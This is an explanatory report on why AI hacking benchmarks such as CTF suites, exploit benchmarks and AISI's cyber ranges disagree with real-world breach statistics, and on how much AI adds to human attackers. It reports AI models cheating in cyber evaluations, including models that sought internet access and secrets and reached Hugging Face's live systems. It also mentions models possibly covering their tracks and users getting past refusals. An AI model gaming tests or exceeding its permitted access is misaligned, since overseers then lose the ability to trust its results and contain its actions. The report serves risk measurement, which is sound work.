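# Why laboratory hacking tests and real-world incident data disagree about AI cyberattacks

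## The two kinds of evidence and how they can disagree

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, disrupt or take data from a computer system without the owner's permission. Since about 2023, attackers have used general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, for parts of this work. Two kinds of evidence help show how much difference the models make. Researchers who test AI models on hacking tasks recorded steep gains in the models' performance through 2025 and 2026. Breach statistics and victim surveys changed much less over most of the same period.

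An attack on an organisation usually has several stages, which security specialists call the attack chain. It begins with reconnaissance, when the attacker looks for promising targets and weaknesses in their systems. The attacker then prepares tools and gains access, perhaps through a software vulnerability (a flaw that lets an outsider do things the program's makers never intended), a stolen password or a deceptive email. The attacker must then keep that access and move from the first machine towards whatever is valuable. In a ransomware attack, the last stage is extortion. The attacker copies the victim's files, encrypts the originals and demands money, so they need to negotiate and collect payment as well as hack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that more than 30 governments and international bodies advise on, found that AI can help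 attackers at several of these stages, though its skill varies considerably between tasks.

### Tests of what a model can do

A capability evaluation is a controlled test of what an AI model can do, in this case at offensive hacking. The tester fixes the target, the tools and the definition of success, then counts how often the model succeeds. Early evaluations were multiple-choice questions about security. Testers moved on to capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, staged hacking puzzles that a model solves by retrieving a planted secret string, and then to cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model or person attempts a complete multi-step attack. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* puts this progression within about two years. Testers kept needing harder tests because the models kept improving. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*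 (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is better.

The main advantage of an evaluation is that the tester sees the failures. If a model solves 30 of 40 tasks, the tester also has a record of the ten it failed and can give the same 40 to the next model. Nobody has anything comparable for real attacks. However, a score holds only for the conditions the tester chose, and Bengio and colleagues note that most evaluations have tested isolated skills rather than a full attack from start to finish.

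A high score also doesn't measure uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with AI than they would without it. The same model may help a beginner a lot but add little for a skilled intruder who is already good at what the model can do.

### Records of what attackers did

Threat intelligence consists of reports by AI companies, security firms and governments on attackers they have observed. The AI companies use provider logs, which record what users asked their hosted models to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) drew on a year of investigations at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and sorted attackers' behaviour by the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of intruders' methods. Provider logs show the use of AI directly, but only on the company's own service. They do not record attackers' use of open-weight models, whose parameters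 anyone can download and run outside the developer's monitoring.

Security firms work from attacks that have already happened. An incident responder is a firm or team that a victim calls in to investigate and contain a breach. Responders see the damage, the system logs and any malicious software the intruder left behind, and they often have to infer from these whether AI was involved.

Incident databases collect published reports, and their compilers fill them in different ways. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions, which MIT researchers then use a language model to classify by type and severity of harm. Entries also differ in how much they cover. One entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, is *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026), which records a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike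 that AI-enabled attacks had risen by 89%. That statistic covers a whole year of attacks but takes up one row, just as a single break-in would.

Breach totals don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. The best-known series is the annual Data Breach Investigations Report from the telecoms company Verizon. According to *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, the 2026 edition covered more than 31,000 incidents, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 31% of the breaches and with stolen credentials in 13%. These categories describe how attackers got in, so a breach is counted the same way whether a person or an AI model found the flaw.

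Surveys include victims who never called a responder or the police. The Pew Research Center (2025) asked US adults about six kinds of online scam or attack. It found that 73% had experienced at least one at some time, and 32% had in the past year. The most common was a fraudulent charge on a bank card, which 48% had experienced at some time. Card fraud is very different from the network intrusion that a cyber range simulates, so the rates in a survey of individuals could easily stay flat while break-ins at companies rose.

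The most useful way to sort this material is by whether anyone had to decide that AI was involved. A labelled count includes only attacks that someone has said involved AI. Examples are CrowdStrike's figure and the public ledger *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), which held 289 reported attacks by 17 November 2026. An unlabelled total, such as the Verizon and Pew figures, includes breaches or victims whatever tools the attacker used.

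A count of attacks labelled as involving AI depends on the person applying the label. According to KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, IBM put the share of data breaches "driven by AI" between February 2025 and March 2026 at one in four. An October 2026 CBS News headline, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, gives a share more than three times as high. The two figures cover different kinds of attack, and "linked to" is looser than "driven by", so they may both be right. Neither figure measures the share of attacks that would have failed without AI. A total that doesn't label attacks by AI use avoids the labelling problem, but it mixes any effect of AI with everything else that changes crime figures, such as how quickly companies fix known flaws or how many criminal gangs are active.

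### What exactly disagrees

A test score is a rate under set conditions, and an incident count is a number of events, so comparing a score of 80% with a total of 80 attacks can't show whether the two kinds of evidence disagree. A fair comparison uses levels for both or growth for both.

By about the middle of 2026, the best models had completed, on some tries, every step of two cyber ranges that the UK AI Security Institute uses. Yet the ledger's 177 reported AI attacks for 2026 up to mid-November would make up less than 1% of the confirmed breaches in a single edition of Verizon's report. The two sources cover different periods and use different definitions, but adjusting the dates would not close a gap that large. Changing who decides which attacks count as AI-driven might close it. If IBM's figure of one in four held for Verizon's total, about 5,500 breaches would be AI-driven, some thirty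 times the ledger's count. Whether the known level of AI attacks is low or substantial therefore depends on whose label one accepts.

Growth looks different. Labelled counts have risen fast: the ledger has 27 attacks for 2024 and 80 for 2025, before the 177 for the unfinished year 2026. Here the tests and the labelled counts agree, at least in direction, and the unlabelled totals are the odd ones out. When the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and again in September 2026, Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one. (Even the comparison of growth rates is loose. A model that goes from 40% to 80% of tasks solved has not become twice as dangerous in any sense that predicts twice as many attacks.)

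The small number of attacks tied to AI and the slow change in the totals are separate puzzles, and they may have different explanations.

The gap opened in 2025, when test scores climbed steadily but the consequences were hard to see. As late as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged AI's effect on the frequency of attacks to be unknown. The gap widened in spring 2026, when Epoch AI combined several hacking tests into one index and found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. Field reports that summer were much less alarming. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarized research released around the Black Hat security conference as showing that attacks were gaining speed and scale but still using the methods defenders already faced. Since September the gap has partly narrowed. Hiscott and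 Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #84*, described an unusually high number of serious incidents in what some experts were calling "Black October". Most of the 16 firms in a Reuters survey, published in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), reported sharp rises that month, though a few saw level caseloads or no increase in severe cases.

### An accounting identity

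Between an attacker's attempt and a published report of an AI attack lie several steps, and cases drop out at each one. Written as a product:

**Published AI attacks = attempts × share using AI × success rate × share discovered × share recognised as AI × share published**

Each term applies only to the cases left by the terms before it. "Attempts" means all attempted intrusions in a period, with or without AI. The success rate is the share of AI-using attempts that succeed. The share discovered is the fraction of those successes that the victim or anyone else notices. The share recognised is the fraction of discovered cases in which someone concludes that AI played a role, and the share published is the fraction of recognised cases that someone describes in public. The equation is true by definition and makes no prediction, but anyone who uses it to explain the gap has to specify which term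 their explanation concerns.

Capability evaluations mainly help estimate one term, the success rate, and only indirectly. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) similarly argues that a risk assessment needs to consider whether attackers adopt the models and what harm could follow, as well as what the models can do.

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly the terms compound. Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts in a year and use AI in 10% of them, or 10,000. If 5% of those succeed, there are 500 successful AI attacks. Victims discover half, leaving 250. Investigators recognise the AI in 10% of these, leaving 25, and someone publishes 10% of the recognised cases. The public record includes only two or three of the 500 successful AI attacks.

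Unlabelled totals need fewer terms:

**Unlabelled total = attempts × average success rate × share discovered**

The average here covers all attackers, with and without AI. A breach total also includes only cases that someone reports to its compiler, and the example treats that share as constant. Suppose that the 90,000 attempts without AI also succeed 5% of the time and that victims again discover half of the successes. There are then 5,000 successful attacks in the year, of which victims discover 2,500. The table shows what happens to both figures when one term doubles and the others stay the same.

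| Term that doubles (invented figures) | Published AI attacks | Discovered attacks of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 2.5 | 2,500 |
| Attempts, by all attackers | 5 | 5,000 |
| Share using AI, from 10% to 20% | 5 | 2,500 |
| Success rate with AI, from 5% to 10% | 5 | 2,750 |
| Share discovered, from 50% to 100% | 5 | 5,000 |
| Share recognised as AI, from 10% to 20% | 5 | 2,500 |
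| Share published, from 10% to 20% | 5 | 2,500 |

The middle column is the same whichever term doubles, so a doubling in published AI attacks does not show whether the models improved, more criminals adopted them or investigators started looking for AI use. The right-hand column is more informative, but AI has only a weak effect on it. When the models double their users' success rate, discovered attacks rise by only 10%, which ordinary variation from year to year could hide. The effect grows as more attackers use AI. If AI users succeed 10% of the time and everyone else 5%, raising the share of attempts that use AI from a tenth to half increases the total by more than a third. If a useful tool spread gradually, one would expect a long flat stretch followed by a visible rise, although other causes could produce the same curve.

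The usual explanations for the gap affect different quantities. If the tests overstate real ability, the success rate is lower than the scores suggest. Slow adoption lowers the share of attacks that use AI. The adoption lag is the delay between a capability becoming available and attackers using it widely. It can last well beyond a model's release if attackers must also obtain or build an agentic attack framework, which is software that lets a model plan and run the steps of an intrusion with little human direction. Limits other than hacking skill mostly reduce the number of attempts, since a gang that can negotiate with only a few victims at a time has little reason to break into hundreds. Unnoticed attacks lower the share discovered, victims or firms that keep quiet lower the share published, and difficulty in telling whether an attacker used AI lowers the share recognised.

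The last of these cannot explain why unlabelled totals are flat, because recognition does not appear in the second equation. A breach still counts towards the total if investigators fail to identify the use of AI. Possible explanations are that the models add little to attackers' success, that few attackers use them, that something else limits the number of attempts, or that a growing share of attacks goes unnoticed. Some other cause, such as better defence, could also be offsetting the effect of AI.

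In practice the terms can change together, so the arithmetic is less tidy than the table. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* raises the possibility that better models will also be better at covering their tracks, in which case the success rate would rise while discovery and recognition fell. Publicity about AI attacks, however, could raise recognition. Both equations also count events without regard to size, so the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, which Claims Journal reported, counts the same as a break-in that disrupts a small firm for an afternoon.

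## What hacking tests measure and what they find

Hacking tests for AI models differ mainly in how much of an attack the model has to carry out. A CTF task is a single puzzle, while a cyber range is a whole network. Exploit benchmarks fall between the two. They usually start from a known flaw in real software and require the model to write code that exploits it. Many of the published results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release.

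In all of these tests, the model works as an agent. A program called the scaffold runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the output to the model, and repeats this until the model succeeds or its budget runs out. Testers usually set the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A larger budget lets the model try more things, so a score means little without the budget.

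### Capture-the-flag suites

In a CTF task, a model gets access to a small, self-contained target, such as a web application or a compiled program. It has to find the weakness, exploit it and submit a secret string called a flag. Scoring is simple because the flag is either right or wrong.

AISI's suite of 96 short tasks covers skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of these tasks and sorts them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, and 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field. Another 19 are for practitioners with three to ten years, and eight are for experts with more than ten.

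No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The testers averaged five runs and allowed up to 50 million tokens in each. At the end of April 2026, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Today reported expert-level scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That 2.8-point gap is smaller than the 4.4-point difference between the two published figures for Mythos Preview. It is also too small to rank the models, because only eight of the 70 tasks are expert-level and a single task can move the average by 12.5 points.

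The same tests show how fast the models work. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to finish one reverse-engineering task that AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours.

Scores from different testers are harder to compare, partly because testers count success differently. AISI reports the average success rate of a single attempt, known as pass@1. For its own CTF suite, OpenAI has used pass@12, which counts a task as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task on 20% of tries has an expected pass@1 score of 20% on that task, but a 93% chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of succeeding at least once in 12 independent tries. The chance of success over many attempts is more relevant when an attacker can retry easily and unnoticed, and the single-attempt rate is more relevant when a first failure would raise an alarm.

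CTF tasks are cheap to run. AISI worked out costs from the developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the older Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

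A model can find the correct flag without doing the hacking the task was meant to require. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) recounts an extreme case from that month, based on preliminary reports from OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to those reports, models in an OpenAI evaluation looked for internet access and secret information that would let them cheat, and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Testers therefore need to read the record of what a model did as well as check its answer.

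### Benchmarks that require a working exploit

An exploit is an input or piece of code that uses a software flaw to give an attacker something useful, such as access to protected files. Epoch AI distinguishes exploit development from vulnerability discovery, which means finding the flaw. An attack through a new flaw needs both skills, but most exploit benchmarks start with a known flaw.

The tests also differ in what counts as success. CyberGym contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities. The model receives a description of each and must write code that crashes the vulnerable program. It gets credit only if the same code does not crash the repaired version, which is evidence that the model hit the right flaw. Most attackers want to go beyond a crash to arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program they choose on the victim's machine.

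ExploitGym requires a model to turn a known vulnerability into an exploit that runs arbitrary code. Its 898 real vulnerabilities come from the core of the Linux operating system, ordinary user programs, and V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model proves success by reading a secret string that it could not otherwise reach, and a separate language model then judges whether it used the intended flaw. The testers switch off the standard protections that make exploitation harder.

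Siddik reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in their strongest configurations, produced 157 and 120 working exploits, or 17% and 13% of the total possible. But that total is too strict a standard, because the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws allow arbitrary code execution. If the highest achievable score is 65%, the two scores rise to 27% and 21% of what is achievable.

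ExploitBench is smaller, with 41 vulnerabilities in V8 in the version that Epoch AI used. Researchers know or strongly suspect that each one permits arbitrary code execution. The standard protections stay on during the test. Testers score each attempt on a ladder of 16 capabilities, with arbitrary code execution at the top, so a model gets partial credit for steps such as reading memory it should not be able to read. A model could therefore score 50% by fully exploiting half the vulnerabilities or by getting halfway up the ladder on all of them.

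By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on this test, according to company figures reported in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The security firm MindFort describes the benchmark OpenAI used as 20 severe V8 vulnerabilities across 13 Chrome releases, so it may not be the same set Epoch AI used. GPT-6 Astra scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have learned from public write-ups of the older ones during training, in which case the perfect score partly reflects memory. The two scores alone don't show which explanation is right, but 39.0% is probably the better guide to how the model would do on a flaw that has only just become public.

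GPT-6 Astra also scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. If OpenAI counted all 898 flaws, the model produced about 380 exploits, more than twice as many as Mythos Preview and roughly two-thirds of the number thought to be feasible.

A few tests require the model to both find and exploit a flaw. OpenAI runs CVE-Bench, a set of web applications with exploitable flaws, without describing the flaws to the model or showing it the source code. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench uses 405 smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, which real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The model receives a contract's code and has to find and exploit a weakness. Epoch AI credits Mythos Preview with a score of 100%, counting a contract as solved if one of eight attempts worked. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra found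 exploitable zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in browser and operating system targets during OpenAI's testing. Nobody could have written up those flaws beforehand, so memory is much less likely to explain the model's success.

The cost of running an exploit benchmark depends mostly on how many flaws it includes. A CTF task cost about $15 with Opus 4.6, and at that rate one pass through ExploitGym would cost around $13,600. The actual cost with a comparable model is probably higher, because ExploitGym's exploits take more work than a CTF task that the model always solves.

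### Cyber ranges

AISI began by adapting public CTF challenges. It later built its own ranges because CTF tasks were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defenders' monitoring, according to Ghanem (2025) in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. In a range, the model gets an objective and has to plan the attack, carry information from one machine to the next and recover when something fails.

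"The Last Ones" is AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the model tries to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The model works with a simple scaffold and a standard set of security tools, and may use up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

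"Cooling Tower" is a range built around operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview initially failed to complete it after getting stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure revealed little about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

In both ranges, the model starts with network access, and AISI deliberately left a route to the objective. There are no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts. Evidence from defended systems is needed to determine how much these omissions inflate the results.

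"Zero Energy", AISI's hardest range so far, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI planted no route to the objective. It wanted to test whether models could discover and exploit an attack path on their own, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

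The table gives AISI's results on the three ranges. Mythos Preview appears twice because AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of the model.

| Range | Model | Complete solves | Budget or median cost per solve | Starting access | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | On the network | Weak, no defenders |
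| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | On the network | Weak, no defenders |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | On the network | Weak, no defenders |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | On the network | Weak, no defenders |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solves | Some internal access, no passwords | Automated controls, no defenders |
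| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | $429 and 42.6 hours | Some internal access, no passwords | Automated controls, no defenders |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 and 15.4 hours | Some internal access, no passwords | Automated controls, no defenders |

The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16. These averages are useful when no model finishes, but they don't show why a model stopped. AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it more generally can't keep a long plan going. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the range. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took GPT-5.5's results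 as a sign that the recent gains were not confined to one model family.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, three solves in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with about 26% to 88%. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because 12 solves in 12 attempts make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely, at least on that network with that starting access.

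Runs on AISI's ranges are also cheap. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open-weight models lagged behind Anthropic's. GLM-5.2 progressed about as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, which was released seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

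News reports of Zero Energy often led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median run took about three times as long and cost over three times as much. Some coverage also contrasted those five hours with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one, and doesn't show how long a human attacker would take.

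AISI found the models' methods as notable as their success rate. Both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

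Several conditions limit what the result shows. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but the test effectively began after a break-in. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. Internet access was off throughout the test.

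OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off as well. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. Safeguards make a considerable difference. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test without safeguards still helps show what the model can do, which is relevant if an attacker gets past the refusals or an open-weight model reaches the same level.

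Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI believes the Zero Energy result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, particularly on the condition about new attacks.

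Other testers' results are more mixed. Mythos 5, the June 2026 successor to Mythos Preview, completed 36.7% of runs on a benchmark of multi-step attacks from Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on separate short tests of network attack and of vulnerability research. It scored 52% on evasion, which means avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI's hardened network and Irregular's fully hardened targets are different test environments, and no common scale exists for comparing how hardened they are.

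### Task length and doubling times

Hacking tests differ in difficulty, so their percentage scores can't be compared directly. To track progress over several years, researchers convert scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. Length is measured as the time a human expert would need to complete the task.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute does this. AISI first gives every task in its short-task suite a human completion time, which it got by timing experts on more than a third of the tasks and asking experts for estimates on the rest. It then measures how often each model succeeds at tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which the success rate is 80%, called the 80% horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of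 2.5 million tokens per task. It would therefore succeed four times in five at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, though the model itself might take more or less time.

The last step is to plot the best models' horizons against their dates and fit an exponential curve:

**H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)**

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and D is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated D at 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, a doubling time of 8 months multiplies the horizon by 2.8, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9.

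Other groups have found similar rates. Data on software engineering tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, in The Decoder, reports that Lyptus Research studied hacking tasks with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. Lyptus put the horizon of the best models it tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, at about three hours for a 50% chance of success, so the figure isn't comparable with AISI's 16 minutes at 80%.

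AISI's estimate of the doubling time does not depend heavily on any one model, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. A bigger worry is that only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and AISI has few timed human attempts at them. If the experts' estimates of how long those tasks take are too high, so are the newest models' horizons.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did too well for the method to measure them properly. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. To estimate an 80% horizon, testers need tasks long enough for the model to start failing, but the longest in the suite takes 12 hours. AISI could conclude that both models were well above the earlier trend, but not how far above, or whether a faster trend had begun.

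The token limit has a similar effect on the whole curve. AISI keeps it at 2.5 million so that it can compare old and new models, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Recent models gain more than older ones from a higher limit, so a low limit can make progress look slower than it is. In a later study, AISI found that raising the limit changed how fast the leading models appeared to be improving.

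### Epoch AI's index and the problem of saturation

Another way to follow progress is to combine many benchmarks into one number. A plain average would be misleading, because few models have taken every test and some tests are much easier than others. Epoch AI dealt with this by adapting the method behind its general index of AI capabilities, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. The general method assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

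**Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))**

C is the model's ability, D is now the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise as ability increases. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be placed on one scale if other models have taken both of their tests.

The curve also shows why saturation hides differences. If a is 1, two hypothetical models with abilities of 5 and 6 score 98.2% and 99.3% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 1, a gap that a few badly written tasks could erase. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 5.5, the same models score 38% and 62%. A test can also be saturated well below 100% if some tasks are faulty or impossible, which is why Epoch AI adjusted the maximum scores for CyberGym and ExploitGym.

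In spring 2026, some commentators argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the abilities of Mythos Preview, since GPT-5.5 matched it on several hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI found two reasons for the apparent tie. Many of the benchmarks in those first comparisons were close to saturated, so neither model could score much higher than the other. Some testers had also used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to selected companies in April was considerably stronger.

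AISI's results follow the same pattern. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint each succeeded in three of ten attempts, and the newer checkpoint succeeded in six. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance, but Mythos Preview also leads on ExploitGym, which has hundreds of flaws and on which all models score well below the maximum.

After adding ExploitGym and ExploitBench to its index and separating the two checkpoints, Epoch AI estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The index supports the claim that Mythos Preview was the stronger model, but the estimates are too uncertain to give a precise figure for its lead.

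The index also doesn't cover all of hacking. Most of its roughly fifteen benchmarks measure exploit development, and when Epoch AI compiled it in June 2026, there was no unsaturated public test of how well models find new flaws in source code. Epoch AI instead looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 large organisations had disclosed, and in May 2026 the total was 262% above the 2025 baseline. The rise coincided with both the release of Mythos Preview and a programme in which Anthropic offered companies up to $100 million in credits to search their own software, so greater spending might explain much of it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked tool for transferring data, had already searched their code with other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one additional flaw, which was minor, and raised four false alarms.

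## How much AI adds to a human attacker

To measure uplift, researchers need to compare attackers who have AI with similar attackers who don't. For a single task, it is the difference between two success rates:

**Uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI**

Some researchers report uplift as a ratio instead of a difference. If AI raises the success rate from 1% to 3%, the rate triples, although the difference is only two percentage points.

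A model's score when working alone doesn't determine how much it adds to a human attacker. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of hacking tasks by itself. An expert who solves the same tasks gains nothing from it except perhaps speed. If the expert also solves 70% but their successes are unrelated to the model's, the two together solve 91% (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), an uplift of 21 points. A novice who solves 5% could gain about 65 points by handing everything to the model, or nothing if they can't use what it produces.

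Some AI developers' safety policies depend on uplift, but they don't always say how much is too much. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer's threshold for cyberattacks is "material uplift". The developer proposes to assess this in controlled trials but does not define "material".

### Trials with human participants

Few researchers have run controlled comparisons of people hacking with and without AI. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields. Each person spent an hour on a simulated attack with search engines but no AI, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with help from Meta's Llama 3 405B model.

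With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole attack. The novices' gain is also hard to interpret because everyone used the model second, after an hour of practice.

AISI later commissioned a larger trial from RAND, a nonprofit research institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, to work with or without AI. The AI group used models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as chatbots. Participants attempted three attack chains, which covered network operations, operating systems, and finding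 and exploiting vulnerabilities.

On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI. The estimated effects of AI access on completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant.

AI may still have raised completion rates. If about half the participants were novices, each group would have had roughly 40. With completion rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference would then be about 22 points either way, so a trial of this size could easily miss an uplift of 18 points. The speed results are even weaker evidence. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but AI may have changed which novices finished.

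The novices' gains were largest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the AI gave them basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. If the same happens outside the laboratory, AI might increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than it increases their success rate. The trial kept the models' safeguards on. Half of the AI group had requests refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up requests.

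In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND then tried the same challenges with newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and a different kind of tool, Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's models run commands themselves. The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and intervened mainly when a process got stuck.

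This study tested the models and had no new human participants. But the earlier trial had shown that people almost never completed the harder challenges unaided. When the success rate without AI is close to zero, nearly all of an agent's success counts as uplift for anyone able to install and start it. RAND's two studies together are therefore good evidence of a large uplift on these challenges, though a trial in which novices use the agents is still needed. One model also saved time and money by building on what another had left behind on a target, so some of the cost figures may be too low for a fresh attack.

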